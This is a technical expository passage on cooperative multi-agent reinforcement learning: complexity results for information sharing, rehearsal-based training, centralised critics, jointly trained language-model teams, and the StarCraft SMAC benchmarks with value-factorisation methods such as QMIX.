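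These results limit how much experience a learner needs, but not how much computation. Liu and Zhang (2023) point out in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that such algorithms rely on a subroutine that solves an intractable planning problem. To make both samples and computation manageable, they require that the team's pooled observations be informative about the state and that the agents share some of their information while acting. If only one of these conditions holds, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

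Sharing gives the agents a common history that they can all base the same plan on. At each step, the plan assigns each agent a rule that maps its remaining private information to an action. If the tiger agents share everything with a delay of one step, an agent's only private information is its latest sound. There are then $3^2 = 9$ deterministic rules per agent and 81 pairs, however long the episode lasts. Without sharing, the private information keeps growing, and so does the number of rules.

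The common history also grows, but if observations are informative, the team can forget all but its recent part at little cost. Liu and Zhang's learning algorithm then needs a number of samples on the order of

$$(|A||\Omega|)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(|S|T|\Omega|/\gamma\epsilon)},$$

where $|A|$ and $|\Omega|$ now count joint actions and joint observations, $\gamma$ measures how informative the observations are, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. This is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. It is a statement about growth and not a practical budget. For a problem the size of the three-step tiger, with $\gamma = 0.7$, a tolerance equivalent to 1 point and $C = 1$, it comes to about $10^{54}$. The numbers of joint actions and observations also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

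Sharing information also does not guarantee the best joint policy. Choosing the best combination of rules at a single step is NP-hard even for two agents, so Liu and Zhang add further conditions for finding the team optimum. One sufficient condition is that only one agent at a time affects the state and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent. Another is that the agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the one below it knows. For teams that share with a one-step delay, they require separate states, observations and reward terms for every agent. These requirements leave the agents almost nothing to coordinate and exclude the tiger problem.

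In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let agents learn which of their past observations and actions to share at each step, and subtract the cost of communicating from the reward. The problem is intractable in general. It can be solved with quasi-polynomial time and samples in several cases where an agent whose observations depend on a teammate's earlier action also has the information that teammate had when it acted. Extra messages can break this pattern, so the paper adds further conditions to preserve it.

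A team that cannot communicate while acting can still pool information beforehand. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves polynomial sample bounds for algorithms that use the hidden state and all agents' data only during training.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's result for independent learners requires no sharing at any stage. It assumes independent transitions and observations, so a partner's hidden history no longer affects what the learner observes, which removes the main difficulty in MCQ-alt's bound. A short window of history can be enough. For instance, if each step halves the influence of old information, ten steps reduce it to about 0.1%. In their simulations of a shared transmission channel and a cooperative grid task, longer windows brought the agents closer to an equilibrium of the original problem. The result guarantees only an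 equilibrium, which can be as poor as $(b,b)$ in the climbing game.

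## Training with the hidden state revealed: rehearsal and centralised critics

The learners in MCQ-alt train under the restrictions they will face later, so each must average over hidden states and partner actions that it never sees. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, proposed lifting some of these restrictions during training. They compare learning to a theatre rehearsal, where actors can use prompters that they will not have in the performance. In their method, reinforcement learning as a rehearsal (RLaR), an observer tells every agent the true state and its teammates' latest actions after each training step. The observer cannot see the agents' private observations. The finished policies must work from local histories alone.

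### How rehearsal works

Because the observer reveals the state, each agent can estimate the rewards $\hat R$, the transition probabilities $\hat P$ and the probabilities of its own observations by counting. Learning then has two stages. In the first, the agents act as if they will always see the state, and learn the value of each joint action at each step:

$$Q(s,t,\mathbf{a}) = \hat R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',t+1,\mathbf{a}').$$

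Learning to act on the hidden state teaches agents what is worth achieving, but not how to act without the observer who reveals it. In the tiger problem, they learn to open the treasure door at every step and never to listen.

In the second stage, each agent learns values that also depend on its local history:

$$Q_i(s,h_i,\mathbf{a}) = \hat R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i',a_i').$$

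Here $h_i'$ is the history $h_i$ extended by the agent's action and new observation. The immediate reward uses the revealed information, but the future term assumes that the agent will have only its history to go on. The first-stage values serve as starting estimates. The agent then averages out everything it will not see later:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \sum_{s,a_{-i}} \Pr(s,a_{-i} \mid h_i)\, Q_i(s,h_i,\mathbf{a}).$$

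The agent finds these probabilities by updating its belief about the state with Bayes' rule and its learned model, and by counting how often its teammates took each action in that situation. After training, it picks the action with the highest $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard the tiger on the left twice and opens the right door on the last step. It may receive 20, 9, −50, −100 or −101 points. Without an observer, it needs to repeat this history and action many times to estimate the average reward. With an observer, it can attribute each reward to a tiger position and a joint action. There are only 18 such combinations, each with a fixed reward, so the agent can learn all the rewards by seeing each combination once. It still has to learn how likely each combination is after its history, and those probabilities change as its partner learns.

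RLaR agents also explore to gain information. In the experiments, an agent sometimes took the action it expected to leave it least uncertain about the state and its teammates' actions, which in the tiger problem is listening. This exploration prepares agents to act without the observer.

### Rehearsal on the benchmarks

A companion paper, *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2013), compared RLaR with concurrent Q-learners that had no observer. The table shows the average gap to the optimal value after 60,000 episodes, as a fraction of that value.

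| Problem | Horizon | Rehearsal | Concurrent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 0.000 | 1.711 |
| Tiger | 5 | 0.053 | 1.191 |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 0.024 | 0.397 |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 5 | 0.002 | 0.650 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 0.000 | 0.874 |
| Robot alignment | 3 | 0.328 | 1.246 |
| Robot alignment | 5 | 0.141 | 0.979 |

In the 2012 study of informed starting policies, the concurrent learners had still not closed the gap on the three-step tiger problem after about 30 million episodes. On box pushing at horizon 4, RLaR found an optimal joint policy in fewer than 20,000 episodes. *Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kraemer, 2013) shows that RLaR also did better on this box-pushing problem than learning in turns from an informed start.

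These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the revealed information. The rehearsing agents also built a model, began the second stage with useful estimates and explored differently. However, they could not have learned this kind of model without seeing the state.

Kraemer and Banerjee designed the robot alignment problem to be hard for learners. Two robots must turn to face each other and then both declare that they are done. In the tested version, only one of eight combinations of headings is correct. A correct joint declaration earns 100 points, while a wrong declaration, or one made by only one robot, loses 100. To check their alignment, one robot must emit an infrared signal while the other stays silent, and the signal gets through only if they already face each other. The robots get no reward for checking until they have learned how to use the result. A planner with the full model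 solves the problem easily, but many RLaR runs did not reach an optimal policy.

Kraemer and Banerjee (2016), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning*, later proved that RLaR converges in probability under certain conditions. They also compared it with an approximate solver that needs no prior model. RLaR found better policies on most problems and horizons, but its way of storing policies scaled less well.

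### Moving the extra information into a critic

Deep learning methods replaced RLaR's tables of histories with neural networks and usually gave the extra information to a critic. Each actor receives only its own local history, while a single centralised critic receives every actor's history. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces the general scheme to planning, where a central computer had always prepared policies for separate agents, and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the scheme.

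In the basic version, each step of training goes as follows:

1. Every agent draws an action from its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$.
2. The trainer records the shared reward $r$ and all the agents' new observations, and the agents draw their next actions $\mathbf{a}'$.
3. The critic computes its error, $\delta = r + \gamma \hat Q(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}') - \hat Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, and adjusts its weights to reduce it.
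4. Each actor moves its parameters in the direction $\hat Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$.

On average, the actors follow the gradient

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} V = \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right],$$

leaving out discounting and summing over the steps of an episode. This is the update of Peshkin and colleagues with a learned value in place of the sampled return. Although the critic is central, it estimates the value of the agents' separate policies, not of what a central controller could achieve. The agents do not need it once training ends.

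MADDPG (Lowe and colleagues, 2017) and COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) made centralised critics popular. MADDPG was designed for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. Each actor outputs one action, $\mu_i(h_i)$, although the original actors used only their latest observations. The critic's slope, $\nabla_{a_i} Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, shows whether a slightly larger or smaller action would be better. MADDPG can also train competing agents, because each has its own critic.

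In the same year, Bono and colleagues proved a policy gradient theorem for centrally trained Dec-POMDP policies in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. They also derived compatible critics, the kind Melo had used, whose weights give the natural gradient. Value factorisation, the other main family of centrally trained methods, builds a joint Q function from one Q function per agent.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

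COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, addresses the problem of credit in a team with one reward. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over all the actions that agent $i$ could have taken, while the teammates' actions stay the same:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

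The actor then uses $A_i$ in place of $Q$. A single network can output the values of all of agent $i$'s alternative actions at once, so computing the baseline requires no extra simulation.

Suppose two robots stand at a large bin. If both lift, the team earns 10 points. If only one lifts, the team loses 2, and if both wait, it earns nothing. A third robot earns 20 points elsewhere. Robot 1 currently lifts with probability 0.25.

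| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | $Q$ | Baseline for robot 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Lifts | 30 | 21 | +9 |
| Waits | Lifts | 18 | 21 | −3 |
| Lifts | Waits | 18 | 19.5 | −1.5 |
| Waits | Waits | 20 | 19.5 | +0.5 |

When robot 2 lifts, for instance, the baseline is $0.25(30) + 0.75(18) = 21$. If robot 1 learned from $Q$ directly, the update for every row would make its action more likely, even waiting while robot 2 tries to lift the bin alone. Robot 1 would still learn to lift, but only because lifting sometimes brings a larger increase. With the baseline, the third robot's 20 points cancel out and the update immediately discourages waiting.

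The baseline does not change the gradient on average, because it does not depend on the action robot 1 took, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi_i$ over an agent's own actions is zero. COMA therefore reduces noise but does not remove poor equilibria. Lifting is better for robot 1 only if robot 2 lifts more than one time in seven, so if both robots start below that rate, both learn to wait.

Amato writes that newer methods tend to outperform COMA and that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although centralised critics are still common. MADDPG still serves as a baseline, as in Syed and Bai's tests.

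### The same gradient on average, with more noise

Researchers often assumed that a centralised critic would give better updates than a separate critic for each agent. In papers from 2021 to 2023, Lyu, Amato and colleagues showed that the two give the same expected gradient if both critics are accurate for the current policies. An accurate local critic estimates the average of the joint value over everything agent $i$ cannot see:

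$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\right].$$

Since $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, it makes no difference to the expected gradient whether this averaging happens inside the critic or over many updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right].$$

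It does affect the noise. Return to the tiger agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice and opens the right door, with a partner that follows the best three-step policy. An accurate local critic always values this action at 11.1. An accurate centralised critic also takes in what the partner heard:

| Partner's two sounds | Probability | Centralised value |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the left | 70.1% | 19.9 |
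| One from each side | 25.5% | 5.7 |
| Both from the right | 4.4% | −100 |

These values also average 11.1, but their standard deviation is 24.5. The agent cannot act on the difference between the rows, so the extra detail only adds noise to its own update.

In practice, neither critic is fully accurate. If the partner switched to opening the left door whatever it heard, the correct local value would fall from 11.1 to −100, and the local critic would have to learn this from new data. The centralised critic's values for this last step would stay correct because they already take the partner's action into account. But it has far more inputs, especially in large teams, which makes its values harder to learn. Amato describes a trade-off between bias from outdated local critics and variance from centralised ones, and notes that the two often perform similarly, as they did in Yang and Liu's test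 with ten agents.

### When a critic sees the state but not the history

A critic that takes in only the true state can be wrong however much data it learns from, even when there is only one agent. Such a critic seems attractive because the trainer often has access to the state, which is much simpler than a set of histories.

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. On the first step, the agent can look inside them for a 1-point penalty or skip looking with no penalty. On the second step, it opens a box, gaining 10 points if the prize is there and losing 10 otherwise. An agent that looked always chooses correctly, so looking is worth $-1 + 10 = 9$. An agent that skipped has to guess, so skipping is worth 0 on average.

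The state is the position of the prize, which looking does not change. If the agent looks half the time, a state-only critic values the second step at $0.5(10) + 0.5(0) = 5$ whether or not the agent looked. It gives looking a score of $-1 + 5 = 4$ and skipping a score of $0 + 5 = 5$, so the actor learns to look less often. If the agent looks with any other probability $p$, the scores are $10p - 1$ and $10p$, so skipping always appears 1 point better and the agent eventually stops looking.

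The original version of COMA used a critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. This critic would get the example right, because the choice of box on the second step carries information about whether the agent looked. The critic would still make the same mistake if the agent had to wait a step between looking and opening a box.

Amato makes the same point about the tiger problem. A state-only critic $V(s)$ has just two values, one for each position of the tiger, but the value of a history rises with each sound that confirms the earlier ones. Listening therefore appears to have no benefit, so the agents learn to guess which door to open.

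The remedy is to give the critic both the state and the histories. Averaging over the states that are possible after a joint history then recovers the correct value:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\right].$$

RLaR's second-stage values, $Q_i(s,h_i,\mathbf{a})$, already combined the state with a local history. Critics that take both as input often perform best in deep learning too, even though the state adds further variance. Amato says the exact reason is unclear. State-only critics can still work well when agents observe nearly everything, or when remembering the past does not help them.

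### Who can reveal the state?

All these methods assume access during training to information that the team will lack later. A team that has to learn after deployment and cannot pool its data must therefore rely on decentralised training.

Kraemer and Banerjee reply that training conditions are often easier to control than conditions in the field. A simulator can reveal the positions of rescue robots that would be out of sight under rubble. For the alignment problem, a laboratory could use an overhead camera connected to a computer to reveal the hidden state. They acknowledge that doing this in the field would be unwieldy, because another robot with a camera would have to follow the team.

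This reply is convincing where a good simulator or laboratory exists. Although the agents start without a model, somebody must know the rules of the world well enough to program a simulator, or be able to reproduce the task under observation. If the simulator differs from the real task, even an accurate centralised critic will evaluate how well policies perform in the simulator rather than in the real task.

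*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) presents a method that needs the true state only in a preliminary phase, to train a model that estimates the state from what an agent can observe. The agents then learn to act together through reinforcement learning, without the true state, a central critic or communication.

### Training language models as a team

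The access problem is smaller for teams of large language models. A developer who runs all the models can record every prompt and response during training, even if the models will later work separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a team as a Dec-POMDP in which a prompt is an observation, a complete response is an action, and the conversation so far is the local history. They treat whole responses as actions because using individual words or parts of words would make episodes very long, and these are hard to reward separately. Some of the state, such as what the user has in mind, remains hidden even from the trainer.

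Their method, MAGRPO, has no critic network. The models produce a group of $G$ joint responses to the same task, and the trainer compares each total reward with the group's average:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}.$$

If four joint responses earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −2, 0, 0 and +2. For each joint response, every model uses the same advantage to adjust the probability of its own response. This is close to the method of Peshkin and colleagues, with the group average as a baseline. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists MAGRPO as the earliest systematic work of this kind that it covers.

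In the writing tests, two 1.7-billion-parameter models worked in parallel without seeing each other's text. In one task, one model wrote a short summary of a post and the other wrote a detailed one. In the other task, they wrote different parts of a research paper's introduction from its abstract. The table gives the reward as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
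| One untrained model with 4 billion parameters | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two untrained models in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Two untrained models, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 |

The trained pair also took 2.1 seconds per task, compared with about 6.5 for the single model. But the reward measured only the lengths of the texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. Only the pair had trained on this reward, so the scores show that it learned to coordinate on these measures, but not that readers would prefer its writing.

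In the coding tests, one model with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's code. The table shows the percentage of unit tests that the combined programs passed, which is a more objective measure. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. Liu and colleagues assembled CoopHumanEval from problems that divide naturally into two parts.

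| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion parameters | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training on the task | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained models in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained models, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

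With one turn, joint training raised the pair's pass rate by 19 percentage points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval. The trained pair did slightly worse than the larger single model on ordinary problems and better on those chosen to suit teamwork. The results for several turns are less comparable with the single model's, because the pair received error reports and could revise its code, while the single model had only one attempt.

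The models developed different ways of dividing the work. Often the helper function contained the main logic and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. Sometimes the main function divided the problem and gave the helper one part. This second approach could be more efficient but led to more errors, because the main model had to guess what the helper would do.

### Better rewards and critics for language models

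Hand-written rewards, such as counts of transition words, are a weak point of these experiments. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains teams from comparisons in which a person or another model chooses the better of two results. On writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, this worked nearly as well as training with a well-defined reward. Learning a reward model from the comparisons usually worked better than adjusting the policies directly, but its success depended on which examples the comparisons covered.

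The number of responses to sample grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If $n$ models try $K$ joint responses at the first turn, and $K$ more after each of those at every later turn, an episode of $H$ turns requires $nK(K^H-1)/(K-1)$ responses. Two models trying four joint responses at each branch need 8 responses for one turn but 680 for four. A critic avoids this growth by estimating how well the rest of the conversation will go.

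Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared MAGRPO with two actor-critic methods, one with a centralised critic and one with a local critic for each model, in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*. All three performed similarly on short writing tasks with frequent rewards. On coding tasks with rare rewards and longer tasks in the video game Minecraft, the centralised critic did best, while MAGRPO needed many more samples and the local critics failed to converge. The result of Lyu and colleagues assumes accurate critics, so these findings do not contradict it. Here, each local critic had to predict rewards while the other model's behaviour kept changing.

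Some papers use group comparisons instead of centralised critics. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) takes this approach, describing centralised critics as resource-intensive and unstable for language models. *DecArena* (2026) compares complete team episodes in groups, starting from a model that has already learned from examples. Group comparisons can also be unstable with several agents, and the survey of orchestration traces describes a method that restores convergence by normalising each agent's advantages separately.

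Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, use a method very close to rehearsal. Each agent has a small recurrent network that summarises the information available to the agent. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions. The correct answers come from the finished episode and the environment's internal state, which reveal much the same information as RLaR's observer. After training, each agent updates its summary using only local information, including any messages it has received.

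The table compares this method, BCMAAC, with a centralised critic that lacks these predictions and with a single trained model. The figures are success rates, except on the two search tasks, where they measure how well the answers match the correct ones.

| Two-agent task | Single model | Centralised critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
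| Searching across languages | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Combining several sources | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Reorganising files | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

Versions that predicted only the hidden facts or only the partner's actions scored between the centralised critic and the full method on every task. But the test sets were small. None had more than 30 tasks, and the one for bridge building had only three.

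These agents could also send each other messages, and some tasks required them to. In the file task, one agent could only read files and the other could only change them, so the first had to report each file's location before the second could move or delete it. A single model that could do both didn't need these messages, and it beat the team trained with the ordinary centralised critic.

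## StarCraft battles: what the main benchmark measured

For several years, researchers compared methods for centralised training with decentralised execution mainly on a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released this benchmark, known as SMAC, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) because most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. In the normal game, one player commands a whole army. In SMAC, a separate agent controls each unit, and the game's scripted program commands the enemy.

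### How the battles work

A unit sees only what lies within a radius of nine. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shields and type of each unit in that circle, and it sees its teammates' last actions. It cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within a radius of six. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory. During training, the learning algorithm may use the true state of the whole battlefield.

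The score is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out. The 14 maps range from battles between equal armies to battles that require a particular tactic. On one map, three long-range Stalkers face five Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. The Stalkers can win only by kiting, alternately retreating and shooting so that the Zealots chase them without catching them. On another, six Zealots must block a narrow passage to hold off 24 Zerglings.

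Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether agents needed memory on two maps. Removing memory made no difference on the map where three Stalkers and five Zealots fought an identical army, but on the other map, agents without memory could not learn to kite.

### Adding and mixing individual values

The leading methods in 2019 came from value factorisation. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, build the joint Q function by simply adding the agents' individual ones:

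$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

The trainer compares the sum of the agents' individual values with the team's reward and adjusts all the individual functions together. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own function, and these choices maximise the sum.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when an individual value rises:

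$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Each agent's recurrent network takes in the latest observation and the agent's previous action, and outputs a value for every possible action.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the actions that the agents took into $Q_{tot}$.
3. Further networks take in the true state and set the weights of the mixing network, which they keep at zero or above.
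4. The trainer compares $Q_{tot}$ with $r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')$ and adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference.

The maximum in the last step is easy to find because it is reached when each agent takes its own best action. With ten agents and twelve actions each, the trainer compares 120 individual values instead of 62 billion joint actions. The mixing network and the true state are not needed after training.

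Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference between QMIX and VDN with a one-step game. Two agents each choose $A$ or $B$. The team earns 0 if both choose $A$, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose $B$. Switching from $A$ to $B$ adds 1 point if the partner plays $A$ and 7 points if the partner plays $B$. VDN cannot represent this because it sums the agents' values, so the switch always adds the same amount. QMIX can represent it, for example by valuing $A$ at 0 and $B$ at 1 for each agent and using a mixing function that turns totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8.

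Now suppose the team earns 2 if both choose $A$. Switching to $B$ loses 1 point if the partner chooses $A$ but still gains 7 if the partner chooses $B$. QMIX would have to rank $B$ both below and above $A$, which is impossible. The same problem arises whenever an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step.

The consequences depend on the rewards and on what the agents have tried. In this game, QMIX can still rank the best pair first. But suppose a mismatch loses 10 points. The table shows the closest values that a monotonic function can produce, first when all four pairs of actions are equally common in the data, and then when each agent plays $A$ 90% of the time.

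| Actions | True reward | Closest fit, pairs equally common | Closest fit, agents mostly play $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $A$ | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| One of each | −10 | −6 | −9.05 |
| Both $B$ | 8 | 8 | −9.05 |

If the agents mostly play $A$, they both choose $B$ in only 1% of rounds, so a large error in the value of that pair adds little to the average error. QMIX then values the best pair at about −9, and the agents stay with $A$. This resembles the trap at $(b,b)$ in the climbing game, although here the trainer has access to both agents' actions.

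In the first tests on SMAC, QMIX had the highest average win rate and won more than 95% of battles on all five easy maps. COMA, the actor-critic method with a counterfactual baseline, did much worse than the value-based methods. Independent Q-learners struggled even on easy maps, but they readily found a winning strategy in a battle with 24 units on each side, where every other method was unstable. QMIX was the only method to make meaningful progress on any of the five hardest maps, and it did so on two of them.

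### PPO with and without a shared critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method from 2017, soon challenged these specialised methods. Plain gradient learners use each run only once, but PPO makes several updates from the same runs and limits how far they can move the policy. Let

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\psi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With $\hat A$ as the estimated advantage of the action, PPO maximises the average of

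$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, \hat A\right),$$

where clipping replaces any $\rho$ outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose $c = 0.2$ and the old policy took an action with probability 0.25. If the action turned out better than average, PPO raises its probability, but the objective stops increasing once the probability passes 0.30. If the action turned out worse than average, the objective stops increasing once the probability falls below 0.20. Taking the minimum ensures that PPO can still correct a change in the wrong direction, however large it is.

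In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs this update with a critic that uses only that agent's local history. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the same kind of actors but gives the critic the true state or the agents' pooled observations. Neither method divides credit among the agents. Clipping applies to each agent separately, so the joint policy can change much more than any one agent's policy. If ten agents each raise the probability of an action by 20%, their joint action becomes $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely.

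In 2020, de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO matched or beat leading joint-learning methods on SMAC with little tuning. Yu and colleagues later found that MAPPO was competitive with or better than the best value-based methods on SMAC and several other benchmarks. A carefully tuned QMIX also did much better than the original. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most maps, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing them.

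### Winning without looking

The high scores did not show how much the agents relied on their observations. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose agents received only their own identity and the current time step, so they could not see enemies, teammates or even their own health. Training still used the true state, as usual, but the finished policies could only follow a fixed script, perhaps with some random variation.

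On several maps, including the battle of 24 units a side, the MAPPO agents without observations did as well as those with them. On others they did worse but still won often. With two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, the MAPPO version learned nothing, while the QMIX version did well. There were only four maps on which neither version learned a good policy:

- five Marines against six
- six Hydralisks against eight Zealots
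- six Zealots against 24 Zerglings
- three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots

Scripts can work because each original map always starts with the same units in the same positions, and little is random after that. In a fully deterministic problem, every agent could predict everything it would see, so some fixed sequence of joint actions would be optimal.

Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict QMIX's joint values from the time step alone, with all features of the state and observations hidden. Its error was below 10% of the average value on all but two maps.

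The agents' limited sight added little difficulty either. The armies start close together, and units can see further than they can shoot, so a unit usually sees what it needs to choose its next action. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice but that the other agent does not know and cannot infer. The sounds a partner hears in the tiger problem meet this definition, but little of the hidden information in SMAC does.

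### What SMACv2 changed

The new benchmark draws each unit's type at random before every battle and randomises the starting positions, either placing the armies opposite each other or surrounding the team with enemies. An agent therefore no longer knows in advance which unit it will control or where it will start. Each type of unit also now has its own sight and attack ranges, close to those in the real game. There are 15 maps, with five sizes of battle for each of the game's three races.

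Ellis and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps. Agents without observations did not learn a good policy on any map. The other agents won about as often as they lost when the armies were equal in size, and very rarely when their 20 units faced 23. QMIX generally did best, although MAPPO was still improving on several larger maps when training ended. MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO, so its central critic helped little. QPLEX, a newer factorisation method that can represent more joint value functions than QMIX, did worse than QMIX on several maps.

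Random armies and positions force agents to use their own observations, but may not force them to depend on what their teammates see. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version, in which six units face five. The first unit to see an enemy can always see it within range. Every other unit has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy; otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that unit for the rest of the battle. The units cannot send messages, so they have to show each other where to attack through their movements and actions.

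QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these maps with $p = 1$, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p = 0$ and did little better with $p = 0.5$. The gap appeared only after Ellis and colleagues removed the list of currently possible attacks that each unit received. With that list, a unit could find targets it could not see.

### Newer factorisation methods and current scores

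Later methods were designed to overcome QMIX's restriction while keeping actions easy to choose. QTRAN (2019) learns an unrestricted joint function alongside a sum of individual ones, but it did poorly even on some of the easiest StarCraft maps. Weighted QMIX (2020) also learns an unrestricted function, and trains the restricted one with less weight on joint actions that the restricted function overestimates. This makes the restricted function less likely to undervalue a rare but good combination.

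Jo, Lee and Han show in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this can still fail when the best joint action changes during learning. In their example, two agents each choose $A$, $B$ or $C$, and if both choose the same action they earn 8, 7 or 6 points respectively. After training the agents, the researchers changed these rewards to 6, 7 and 8. QMIX failed both before and after the change, and Weighted QMIX did not switch to $C$.

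Their method, S2Q, keeps several restricted joint functions. The first learns the best joint action. The next learns from targets that lower the value of that action, so it finds the second-best one, and so on. During training, the agents usually act on the best function but sometimes all switch together to one of the others, more often to those with higher values. In the example with the 10-point penalty, they could try $(B,B)$ together instead of waiting until both happen to explore $B$ at once.

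The agents need to communicate during training to make these joint switches, but the finished policies do not need messages. On six hard maps from the original SMAC, S2Q won 73.4% of battles on average and QMIX won 43.9%. Joint exploration accounts for much of the gain:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full S2Q | 73.4% |
| Without the unrestricted joint function | 70.6% |
| Always acting on the best function | 55.2% |
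| Each agent choosing a function separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

The same idea also improved VDN and QPLEX, although the gains differed widely between maps. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Battle | VDN | VDN with S2Q | QPLEX | QPLEX with S2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 61.9 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 13.8 | 61.4 | 47.3 | 63.2 |
| Mixed army, 10 against 12 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
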